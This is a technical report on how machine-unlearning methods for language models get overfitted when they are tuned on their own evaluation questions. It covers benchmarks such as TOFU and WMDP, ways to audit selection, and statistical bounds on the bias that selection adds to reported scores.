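# Overfitting to the forget set when unlearning methods are tuned on their own evaluations

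## What an unlearning evaluation measures and how it can be overfitted

Machine unlearning means trying to remove selected data or knowledge from a machine-learning model after training. Researchers first pursued it for privacy reasons. Regulations such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. Authors and publishers raised similar demands over copyrighted text. Safety researchers now apply the same techniques to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

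An unlearning evaluation measures removal, which is how much of the target knowledge is gone, and retention, which is how much of everything else remains. Either measurement can mislead because of overfitting, where a result holds for the examples or questions that produced it but not for similar ones. The risk is high in unlearning because researchers often try many versions of a method, use a set of questions to choose between them, and then publish the scores on those same questions.

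### The retraining ideal and its substitute

The clean way to remove data from a model is to train a new model without that data. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) base their definition of unlearning on this ideal in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, which followed a competition they ran in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces. If $D$ is the full training data, $S$ the part to delete and $A$ the training procedure, then the original model is $A(D)$ and the retrained model is $A(D \setminus S)$. An unlearning algorithm $U$ is meant to turn the original model into the retrained one with a fraction of the computation that retraining takes.

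Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so each random seed gives a slightly different model and the comparison is between two distributions of models. $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the distributions coincide and no test of any kind could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

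Estimating those distributions takes many models. The competition's guidelines called for more than 500 copies, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, judged infeasible for language models. Even retraining one copy is usually impractical, because outsiders often cannot get the training data and retraining on it would cost too much (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). So researchers question the unlearned model instead. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82 percent did this, with one set of questions about the target and another about everything else.

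Papers tend to use "forget set" for both training data and test questions, so this report uses separate terms. A method trains on *forget data* to remove knowledge and on *retain data* to preserve the rest. *Forget questions* and *retain questions* are the test items that measure what knowledge was removed and what was preserved. A score on the forget data only measures the method's effect on examples it trained on. The forget questions are supposed to measure whether the knowledge is gone.

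### Four methods

All four of the methods that recur in this literature fine-tune the original model, which means that they train it a little further.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget data, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) calls it one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods, but it does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge.

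**Gradient difference** adds that protection by minimising $-L(\text{forget data}) + L(\text{retain data})$, where $L$ is the average loss. The model gets worse on the forget data while training on the retain data.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. It minimises the average of $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p}{p_0}\right)$ over the forget set, where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives a forget example, $p_0$ is the original model's probability for it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. This multiplies each example's gradient-ascent step by $2p^{\beta}/(p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta})$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the example becomes less likely, so NPO makes smaller updates on text the model has already forgotten. Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

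**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for forget data toward $c\mathbf{u}$, a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ scaled by a coefficient $c$, and keeps the activations for retain data close to the original model's.

Each method has settings whose best values aren't known in advance. For RMU, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) independently tunes the target layer, the layers to update, the groups of parameters within them and the coefficient $c$. The learning rate, the weight of the retain term and the stopping point must also be chosen, so there can easily be hundreds of possible combinations, each called a *configuration*.

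### Four benchmarks

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, uses 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, and the researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which correspond to 40, 200 or 400 questions. The models learned about these authors only through fine-tuning, so the retraining ideal is practical and requires only fine-tuning a second copy without the authors to be forgotten.

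TOFU's main removal score, "forget quality", is based on a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to five false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true one. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, treats any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That reading is generous, because a high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and with 40 questions it can easily miss a real one. Retain questions cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

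TOFU tests forgetting on the forget data itself, apart from the altered answers. Results on the benchmark also show why zero is the wrong target for word overlap with the true answers. In *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the retrained model had never seen the true answers in the smallest forget set, yet its own answers had a word-overlap score of 0.408 with them.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a safety benchmark. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned 4,157 four-option questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The release now in use has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The forget data are biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain data are general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues left chemistry out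 of the unlearning because they doubted that the benefit was worth the damage to general ability. Retention is measured as accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. There is no retrained model to compare against, so the usual target for forgetting is 25 percent accuracy on the WMDP questions, the score expected from random guessing.

Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training because they wanted removal to spread from limited samples to a whole field. But the forget data only loosely matches the questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget data for long words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity ones, and many of those matches were coincidences. A method could erase everything it was given and still leave many questions answerable. If accuracy on the cybersecurity questions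 falls to 25 percent, much of that fall must come from effects that reach beyond the forget data.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of real documents, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and supplies their full text as forget data. It checks whether the model still recites the text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether an outsider could detect that the model was trained on it, and how well other knowledge survives, including after larger and repeated deletions. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that the news articles have 100 forget questions. The retain text used in training is separate from the retain text on which the test is based.

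A retrained model serves as the reference here too. On the forget questions about news, the original model scored 63.9 for overlap with the true answers and the retrained model scored 33.1. Gradient ascent reduced this score to 0, but it also reduced the score on the retain questions from 55.2 to 0. NPO without a retain term did the same. With a retain term, NPO scored 40.5 on the retain questions but still scored 54.6 on the forget questions, much closer to the original model's score than to the retrained model's.

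*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) supplies the least material, giving only the names of 200 famous people to forget and the original model, with no forget or retain data. It suggests having the model write about each person and using that text as forget data. The test has 13,131 forget questions: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts meant to elicit the knowledge. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring facts that the model should retain. Thaker and colleagues argue that when no forget data defines the target, the test questions tend to define it instead.

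### Three failures in one small example

Suppose a model has learned 20 facts about an invented novelist, Ilse Marrow, from the forget data, which consists of 20 question-answer pairs. One pair asks where Marrow was born, and the answer is Tromsø. The evaluator has a separate test of 20 four-option questions, one for each fact. Before unlearning, the model gets nearly all of them right. A model not trained on any facts about Marrow would get about 5 right by guessing.

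*Example overfitting* occurs when the method suppresses its own training examples and little else. The model produces nonsense when asked the birthplace question in the wording of the forget data, but still answers Tromsø when asked which Norwegian city Marrow comes from. Maini and colleagues warned of this kind of change, confined to the neighbourhood of a particular query. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which merely rewording the input raised an "unlearned" model's score tenfold. The failure would show up on the evaluator's separate test, but not on one that repeated the forget data word for word.

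*Selection overfitting* can occur without a fault in any single training run. Suppose a researcher tries 30 configurations, and each leaves the model partly unlearned, with an even chance of answering any given question correctly. Each should score about 10 out of 20, but scores vary by chance. If that variation is independent across configurations, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the 30 scores 6 or lower. The researcher picks that one and reports that the model is close to guessing, though its expected score on 20 new questions is still 10.

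The questions used to make the choice are the *selection questions*, and the difference between the two scores, here four questions out of 20, is the *selection gap*. Real configurations have more of their chance errors in common than these do, so the toy figure is a poor guide to the size of the gap in practice. Published evaluations do leave room for such a gap, though. On MUSE's 100 news questions, Lee and colleagues give the retrained model's score of 33.1 a 95 percent interval from 26.8 to 39.5, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports each method at the training epoch with the highest forget quality on TOFU.

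The remaining failure, *missed knowledge*, is a flaw in the test. The model gets 5 out of 20, and would get about a quarter of any other set of four-option questions on Marrow, because unlearning has broken its ability to answer questions about her in that format. But it still fills in Tromsø when given the start of a sentence about her childhood in a Norwegian port. Jin and colleagues saw something similar on RWKU, where fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts elicited knowledge that plain questions no longer did.

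The scoring rule can be flawed as well as the format. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it, then checked how well common metrics separated the two groups. Word overlap scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. This means that if one model is picked at random from each group, word overlap ranks the two in the wrong order about one time in five.

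Adding more questions of the same kind fixes selection overfitting, but not example overfitting or missed knowledge. With 2,000 questions instead of 20, the best of the 30 half-cleaned configurations would score around 48 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A smaller set of *sealed questions*, which nobody scores a model on until the configuration is frozen, also gives an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one. Detecting example overfitting requires questions that differ from the forget data in wording or content, and fixing it requires a better unlearning method. Even ten thousand more four-option questions would not detect missed knowledge, because they would only measure four-option accuracy more precisely. These errors can also add up. A model reported to answer 6 out of 20 questions correctly may really answer 10 out of 20 fresh questions in the same format,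 and 18 out of 20 in a different format.

### Why a wrong pass costs more in safety work

All three failures make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. Overfitting to an ordinary ability benchmark leaves a developer with a system weaker than advertised, and users soon notice. After unlearning, the model retains more knowledge than its developer believes, and this may stay hidden until someone prompts it in the right way. Wrongly failing a model leads to another round of work, while wrongly passing one leaves hazardous knowledge in a model that people have stopped worrying about.

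How much a good evaluation result reassures people depends on what the unlearning is for. Li and colleagues recommend unlearning because other safeguards can fail. Users can get around a model's trained refusals, but they can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and keeping the unrestricted one for approved users such as virologists. Under that arrangement, the public model may have few other safeguards if the apparent removal was an artefact of tuning.

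A pass on WMDP is also indirect evidence at best that a model has lost dangerous knowledge, because the benchmark leaves out the most dangerous material and asks about knowledge that borders on it. In the WMDP paper's check of this proxy, two models scored about the same on 122 biosecurity questions too sensitive to publish as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, but it covers only one unlearning method, and the withheld questions had the same four-option format. The paper warns that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues still found four papers that relied on it alone.

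Developers also use these scores outside unlearning research. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the biology and chemistry questions to compare a new coding model's hazardous knowledge with that of similar systems. The new model scored 78.1 percent on biology, and the highest scorer got 86.4 percent. An unlearning method tuned on those questions could lower such a score without removing nearly as much knowledge as the drop suggests.

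## Finding where evaluation scores shaped the method

An auditor can often establish whether researchers tuned a method on the evaluation questions whose results they later report. Papers and code repositories contain traces of many choices, and the job logs of an in-house project contain traces of nearly all of them. For every choice that went into the final model, the auditor asks which scores the researchers had already seen and how many alternatives they had compared using those scores.

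The unit to count is a *look*, which is any time a person or a search program gets a result on some questions while the method can still change. Scoring a frozen model for the results table counts as a look only if the team goes back to training because the results are disappointing. Reading a few of the model's answers also counts, even if nobody computes a score, because it can prompt the same changes.

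For an in-house project, the quickest way to count possible looks at the evaluation is to list by date every job that opened the file of forget or retain questions and every change to the method. Each job that precedes a change counts as a possible look. For a published paper, the count is usually a lower limit, since authors don't have to report unsuccessful runs.

### The choices to check

| Choice | Trace in a paper or its code | What to count |
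|---|---|---|
| Settings, including layer and loss weights | Search ranges, sweep scripts, unexplained exact values | Configurations with a score, including preliminary runs |
| Stopping point and seed | Results from the "best epoch" or best run; evaluation calls inside the training loop | Checkpoints and seeds with a score |
| Forget and retain data | Unused data sets; filters that mention the benchmark | Data sets compared |
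| Prompts, classifiers and output filters | Templates, keyword lists, thresholds | Versions tried and test items read |
| Metric | Metrics in the code or appendix but not in the headline result | Metrics, and ways of combining them |
| Benchmark | Evaluation scripts for benchmarks missing from the paper | Benchmarks run, against benchmarks reported |
| Inherited ideas | Defaults and components from earlier papers | Earlier papers whose authors tuned on the same questions |

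Hyperparameter grids are the easiest to count. For LLMU, a comparison method on WMDP, Li and colleagues list four learning rates, three numbers of training steps and three forget weights, for a total of 36 configurations. Their grid for SSD, another comparison method, also has 36 configurations, but they chose its ranges after "initial manual hyperparameter exploration", so the true number of evaluations is higher.

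The size of the search for their own method is harder to determine. One version of the WMDP paper presents CUT, a close relative of RMU. Both methods push activations in a particular direction, which CUT computes from pairs of prompts and RMU draws at random. Li and colleagues varied CUT's layer from the third to the last, tried five numbers of training batches, and searched retain weights in a range that they describe with five values. Their smaller model has 32 layers, which leaves 30 to try. Varying one setting at a time would take about 40 runs, and the full grid would take 750. Their final retain weights, 5,000 for one model and 7 for the other, are not among the five listed values, so there were probably further runs.

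They plot the results of this search as WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy, so they had scores on the benchmark's own questions for the configurations they were choosing between. They give no rule for choosing among them and mention no separate validation questions. Although the benchmark questions stayed out of training, they could still have used the scores to choose which trained model to publish. A coefficient or retain weight that suits CUT may not suit RMU, so an auditor of RMU would need the record of RMU's own search.

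The stopping point can be one of the settings searched in such a grid, where it is easy to miss. LLMU originally stopped once the forget loss reached a set maximum. Li and colleagues replaced that rule with a fixed number of steps and then searched over the number. In other projects, the evidence is a line of code in the training loop that scores the forget questions after every epoch. Ten epochs then give ten looks at the evaluation, although neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that a lucky score is less likely than it would be among ten separate runs.

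Data choices are easy to miss because they come before any training. The biology forget data for WMDP include the papers that the question writers worked from. That probably explains much of the close match between the biology questions and the forget data, so a good biology score is little evidence of how well the method would work for a developer who has to assemble forget data without knowing the test. For the retain data, Li and colleagues collected biology and computing texts, but used general Wikipedia text instead because they found that CUT worked better with it.

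An evaluation metric can also be part of the method. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ECO, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier flags prompts that ask about the forget topic, and ECO corrupts the numerical form in which the model receives them, so that it answers badly. A search sets the strength of the corruption by measuring how far the evaluation metrics are from the values expected of a model without the knowledge, such as 25 percent accuracy on four-option questions. Each step measures this at a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength, so a search of 50 steps takes 100 measurements. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues ran the search on 100 questions that GPT-4 had written, so those are the selection questions for this setting.

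The choice of benchmark is harder to audit from a paper alone, because a benchmark on which the method failed may not appear in it. The repository sometimes still contains the script for that benchmark. But most authors choose from a short list. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from a public list of unlearning work. Of these, 31 percent used TOFU or WMDP, and five benchmarks accounted for nearly half of all evaluations. The papers that used those five received more than 80 percent of the citations.

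This concentration matters when teams borrow ideas. A team that starts from the best-known method on TOFU benefits from every time the method's inventors checked their TOFU scores, even if the team never checks its own. An auditor can't sensibly express this benefit as a number of runs, but can list each borrowed component and default setting and note which benchmark it was tuned on.

### Cases from 2024

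Thaker and colleagues documented several cases in which knowledge of the test questions shaped a method. The clearest case involves PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions and answers. Although it comes with a separate test set, they found two papers whose claims of successful unlearning were based only on items also used for training. An auditor can catch this by comparing the file that the training script loads with the file that the evaluation script loads.

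To show how little it takes to score well on TOFU, they built a deliberately crude filter. Nearly every TOFU question-answer pair contains the full name of the author it concerns, so the filter searches the question and the model's answer for the exact name of anyone on the forget list. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with a refusal, but the information stays in the model. The filter blocked every forget question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7 percent in the largest, where it missed one pair that contained only a last name. It blocked no retain questions.

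ECO shows how a method can exploit an unintended feature of its test. In the June 2024 version, Liu and colleagues trained the WMDP classifier on the test questions instead of the forget data. The evaluation software puts a sentence before every question that begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and ends with a topic. The topic generally included the word "college", as in "college biology", for the MMLU questions that the model should still answer, but it did not for the WMDP questions. The classifier learned to rely on this difference and separated the two sets perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 percent, which is worse than guessing.

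Changing the template and scoring the model again exposes the problem immediately. Counting how often developers checked the evaluation scores would not have exposed it, because a model can learn such a shortcut in a single training run.

Liu and colleagues have since revised ECO. They now train the WMDP classifier only on synthetic questions, tune its threshold on a separate validation set, and don't use the real questions until the evaluation. The criticism that ECO trained on the test questions therefore applies only to the first version. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, the revised method reduces accuracy to 24.7 percent in biology, 26.5 percent in chemistry and 24.4 percent in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy stays at 58.9 percent. But an auditor can't tell from good scores under the standard template whether the new classifier still depends on that template. Liu and colleagues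 also chose between two ways of setting the threshold "based on its empirical performance", so an auditor should check which questions they used to measure that performance.

Thaker and colleagues also built their own classifier by adding a small output layer to the language model Llama-2-7B. When they trained it on WMDP's forget data, it recognised WMDP questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. So they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half.

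| Accuracy (%) | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Classifier, all questions | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 55.7 |
| Classifier, unseen half | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 |

The classifier matches RMU on biology and does much worse on cybersecurity. Its removal scores are no worse on the unseen half than on all the questions together, so it had not just memorised the questions. MMLU accuracy is 1.6 points lower on the unseen half, which may mean that the classifier wrongly flags slightly more harmless questions when they are new. But even a fair split leaves the classifier with its main advantage, which is that it had seen hundreds of questions by the same writers in the same format. The forget data alone had not been enough to teach it to recognise such questions.

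### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the test

A rule against using the test is hard to apply to output filters. A company asked to forget the novelist Ilse Marrow knows her name, and it would be odd to forbid the company to use it. Thaker and colleagues make a similar point about WMDP. Rules that required every method to use the forget data, or to ignore the kind of question that users ask, would exclude filters that work well in practice.

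A workable way to check whether the evaluation shaped a design choice is to imagine that a different team had written the questions from the same description of what the model should forget. If the designers would still have made the choice, it rests on knowledge of the task, whereas a choice that makes sense only for the actual questions was fitted to the evaluation.

The list of names in the TOFU filter passes, since anyone who asks for deletion has to say whom it concerns. The exact match on the full name fails, because it works only if every question or answer contains that name. A different team might well have asked about "the novelist from Tromsø", and if the answer also omitted Marrow's name, the filter would let the question through. The first ECO classifier fails outright, because the word "college" has no connection with hazardous knowledge.

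The classifier trained on half the questions falls in between. As Thaker and colleagues note, the same procedure would be legitimate if a company trained on real user queries collected after deployment. That depends on whether the developer would have such examples in practice, and whether they resemble the test questions. A company with a million ordinary chat messages still has few four-option exam questions about virology. The synthetic questions in the revised ECO avoid the test items, but if they imitate the exam format, the classifier's success may still depend partly on a format that few real users would choose.

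An auditor can apply this test by asking whoever wrote the code where each keyword list, template and threshold came from. The deletion request and the benchmark's public description are acceptable sources. If an item came from looking at the questions the method got wrong, those questions are now selection questions.

A filter can come from a clean selection process and still fail to meet the definition of unlearning. Liu et al. and Thaker et al. agree that a fixed refusal doesn't match the behaviour of a retrained model, which would usually give a wrong answer.

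### Disclosure in two papers from 2026

Two recent papers discuss selection, but two are too few to show how often papers omit it.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) report in *Learning What to Forget* how many settings they tried for each method. Their own method, ATWU, learns which words in the forget data carry the knowledge to remove and concentrates the unlearning on them. On TOFU, they ran 50 trials per method on a 1-billion-parameter model and then tried five learning rates on an 8-billion-parameter one. On RWKU, they ran 20 trials and then tried five learning rates. They therefore scored each method 55 times on TOFU and 25 times on RWKU.

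They chose between TOFU trials using a cheap metric called extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete a true answer word for word after seeing little or none of it. They reported results on a different metric, in which another language model grades answers to reworded questions, because each pass of that evaluation cost about $180 in grading fees. But the trials and the main results used the same TOFU forget set, so none of its questions were held out from tuning.

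Reporting a different metric from the one used for selection gives some protection against overfitting. In the paper's comparison of methods on the smaller model, FUNDIAL almost ties with ATWU on the extraction score used for selection, at 0.712 against 0.717. But it scores only 35.4 against ATWU's 78.1 on the reported measure of unlearning quality, so a lucky extraction score doesn't guarantee a good reported one. The protection is incomplete because both metrics test the same facts about the same 20 authors, and a configuration that happens to suit those authors can improve both scores.

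The figures of 55 and 25 are also lower limits. Yüce and colleagues mention preliminary runs that helped them set some search ranges, and in one case they discarded the top-ranked trial of a rival method because it had forgotten too little. The settings they chose for the other methods on TOFU are mostly uneven numbers such as 0.12 and 4.39, as expected from an automatic search over a continuous range, but those for ATWU are 0.5, 3, 7 and 0.05, with learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.000015. A likely explanation is that a configuration the team had already set by hand won the search or replaced its result. The starting configuration for an older method comes from an earlier paper, but for a new method it has to come from the team's own previous runs, which the 55 trials don't include.

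In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a model's unsupported claims to locate the neurons to suppress. They write that they excluded the final test prompts and answers from training, model selection and early stopping, which is the kind of statement an auditor hopes to find. They tuned a single setting, the weight of the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, on "a small validation slice". They also report the spread over three random seeds for most results.

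They don't give the size of the slice, and on TOFU its contents matter more than its size. TOFU uses the same questions for forgetting and for evaluating it, so a separate slice exists only if somebody splits them. An auditor should ask for the list of items in each part.

The metric Zhang and colleagues use is also questionable. On a companion task to WMDP, where the goal is to forget economics questions taken from MMLU, they count lower accuracy as better, however low it falls. Their method scores 14.2 percent, far enough below chance to suggest that the model is systematically selecting wrong answers, which it could hardly do without retaining some of the knowledge.

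Finally, the paper includes a map of how two settings affect the TOFU average and forgetting on the companion task, with an arrow at a recommended combination. If the team drew the map before fixing its settings, it had seen the reported TOFU average for every combination on the map before choosing one. Only the dates of the runs could show whether it did. The team kept the term that preserves the original behaviour, even though removing it raises the TOFU average from 0.770 to 0.784 on the largest forget set, which suggests that the team was not simply maximising the TOFU average.

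## Estimating how much selection can inflate a score

An auditor needs to know how many configurations a team compared and how much each score varies by chance to estimate the bias of the winning score, which is the selection gap to expect on average.

### The best of k equally good configurations

Suppose a team tries $k$ configurations that all leave the model with the same true accuracy $p$, which is the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of similar forget questions. On a test of $n$ questions, each measured score is $p$ plus an error. The typical size of that error is the standard error,

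$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and with more than a few dozen questions the errors are close to normally distributed. The team picks the configuration with the lowest score. Since none is truly better than the others, the winner's whole advantage is luck. If the errors are independent, the bias is $\sigma m_k$, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. (The lowest draw lies as far below the average as the highest lies above it, so the same number serves for both.)

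There is no simple formula for $m_k$, but there is a simple upper limit. Let $M$ be the largest of the draws $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$. For any $t > 0$, $e^{tM}$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{tZ_i}$, and each of those has expected value $e^{t^2/2}$. Jensen's inequality says that $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tM}]$, so

$$e^{t m_k} \le k e^{t^2/2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m_k \le \frac{\ln k}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

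The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$, which gives $m_k \le \sqrt{2 \ln k}$. For 200 draws, the bound is 3.26 and the actual value is 2.75.

Suppose 200 configurations each have a true accuracy of 27 percent on WMDP's biology questions. With the 1,273 questions that *ICCU* counts, the standard error is 1.2 points and the bias is 3.4 points. The team would report about 23.6 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though every model's true accuracy is above that. With 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the standard error is 7 points and the bias is about 19 points. The normal approximation slightly overstates the bias for such a short test, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 18 points.

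| Configurations | $m_k$ | Bias with 1,273 questions | With 100 questions | With 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 6.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 22.8 |

The bias depends much more on the number of test questions than on the number of configurations tried. Going from 200 configurations to 1,000 adds only 0.6 points of bias on the long test, whereas quadrupling the number of questions halves the bias.

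In the first version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues report that CUT lowered biology accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on what were then 1,520 questions. If they chose among about 40 configurations with independent errors, selection would bias the score by about 2.5 points. That is a small part of the 36-point drop, so the method clearly had an effect. But the claim that matters for safety is that accuracy fell to "near random", and 2.5 points is more than half of the remaining 4.3-point distance to chance.

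### Shared errors and real differences

Independent errors are the worst case for a fixed list of configurations. Two configurations that differ only slightly in learning rate will mostly get the same questions right, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores together. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, each error can be written as

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right),$$

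with one shared draw $Z$ and a separate draw $Z_i$ for each configuration. The shared part shifts every score equally and can't affect which configuration wins. Only the separate part does, so the bias becomes $\sigma m_k \sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.9$, the 3.4 points in the WMDP example shrink to 1.1. The shared part still makes the reported score uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction, but it doesn't systematically flatter the model.

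A team that saved each configuration's answers can calculate $r$. If two configurations have the same accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction $d$ of the questions, then $1 - r = d / (2p(1-p))$. At 27 percent accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that exactly one is right on about 50 of the 1,273 questions. If the configurations were independent, that number would be about 500.

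Competing models often have highly correlated scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. When they repeatedly split the test data at random, the scores of the top 50 submissions tended to rise and fall together, which they attribute to related models failing on the same examples. This may not hold for unlearned models. Models that still retain the material get the same questions right under many configurations, but models that score close to chance are nearly guessing and may get different questions right. The correlation may therefore be lowest among the near-chance models from which teams pick their winner.

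Real differences between configurations also reduce the bias, because the winner then wins partly on merit. If the true accuracies are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors are independent, the bias is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\,m_k.$$

With $\tau$ at 5 points, the bias in the WMDP example falls to 0.8 points. But a search for strong removal tends to produce a cluster of configurations near chance, because removing knowledge usually doesn't push accuracy much below that. A reasonable shortcut is to count only the configurations in that cluster. If 20 of the 200 are in the cluster, $m_{20}$ is 1.87 and the bias is 2.3 points.

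### Selecting on removal and retention together

Nobody who wants a usable model selects on the forget score alone, since a model that outputs nonsense would win. One common alternative is to maximise a difference, such as MMLU accuracy minus WMDP accuracy. The two tests use different questions, so their sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_R^2},$$

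where $F$ stands for the forget questions and $R$ for the retain questions. The difference has a bias of $\sigma_D m_k$, and each test contributes in proportion to its variance, so the forget score is too low by $m_k \sigma_F^2/\sigma_D$ and the retain score too high by $m_k \sigma_R^2/\sigma_D$.

MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so an accuracy of 57 percent has a standard error of only 0.4 points. In the running example, again with independent configurations, the winner's forget score is therefore too low by 3.2 points and its retain score too high by 0.4. Selection distorts the noisier score more, and shortening the retention test can easily make it the noisier one. If the team uses only 400 MMLU questions to save time during the search, the forget score is too low by only 1.5 points, but the retain score is too high by 6.1.

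The other common rule is to set a floor on retention and choose the configuration with the lowest forget score among those that clear it. Aggressive settings usually remove more but also do more damage, so configurations whose true retention is just below the floor tend to have lower forget scores than those above it. If one of them clears the floor because of noise in the measurement, it is likely to be chosen.

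For example, suppose the original model scores 58 percent on MMLU, a team requires unlearned models to score above 55 percent, and it tries 20 aggressive configurations whose true accuracy is 52 percent. On 400 questions, each configuration has an 11 percent chance of passing. If their errors are independent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one passes, and those that pass score about 56 percent on average. The team then reports a loss of 2 points when the real loss is 6. On the full 14,000 questions, a configuration with a true accuracy of 52 percent would practically never pass. One at 54 percent would pass about once in 110 tries, so a set of 20 would still produce at least one false pass about one time in six.

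In such a case, the winner's low forget score may be entirely real. An auditor who uses fresh questions to check only removal would find nothing wrong, because the selection error is in the retention score.

The same arithmetic applies to any pass mark, including the p-value of 0.05 that researchers use on TOFU. If each configuration has a one in five chance of passing and their errors are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten will pass.

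### Forget scores below chance

A forget score below 25 percent probably means either that the search selected a score that was low by chance, like the 23.6 percent above, or that the model still recognises the right answers and avoids them, as Zhang and colleagues' economics result suggested.

The size of the shortfall helps to tell these apart. On 1,273 questions, the lowest score among 200 configurations with a true accuracy of exactly 25 percent would be about 21.7 percent on average. Luck would therefore produce a score of 22 or 23 percent after a long search, and the true accuracy may well be above chance. A score of 15 percent is far too low to be luck on a test that long, so the auditor should look at which options the model chooses. It may always pick the same letter, and that letter may seldom be correct.

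Some teams avoid rewarding scores below chance by choosing the configuration that scores closest to 25 percent. This stops the search from favouring models that avoid right answers, but it also removes the warning that a below-chance score would give. Among 200 independent configurations, each with a true accuracy of 27 percent, one will almost certainly score within a fraction of a point of 25. The reported score then looks like perfect forgetting, although it is about 2 points below the true accuracy.

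### Choosing each attempt in light of earlier scores

All the calculations so far assume that the list of configurations didn't depend on the scores. A grid written down in advance meets this condition even if the team runs it over several months. For such a list, Blum and Hardt give a guarantee that doesn't need normal errors or independent configurations. The probability that any of the $k$ measured accuracies is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

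$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For 200 configurations and 1,273 questions, no score is off by more than 5.9 points, with 95 percent confidence. Doubling the number of configurations to 400 raises the limit only to 6.2 points, because the limit grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

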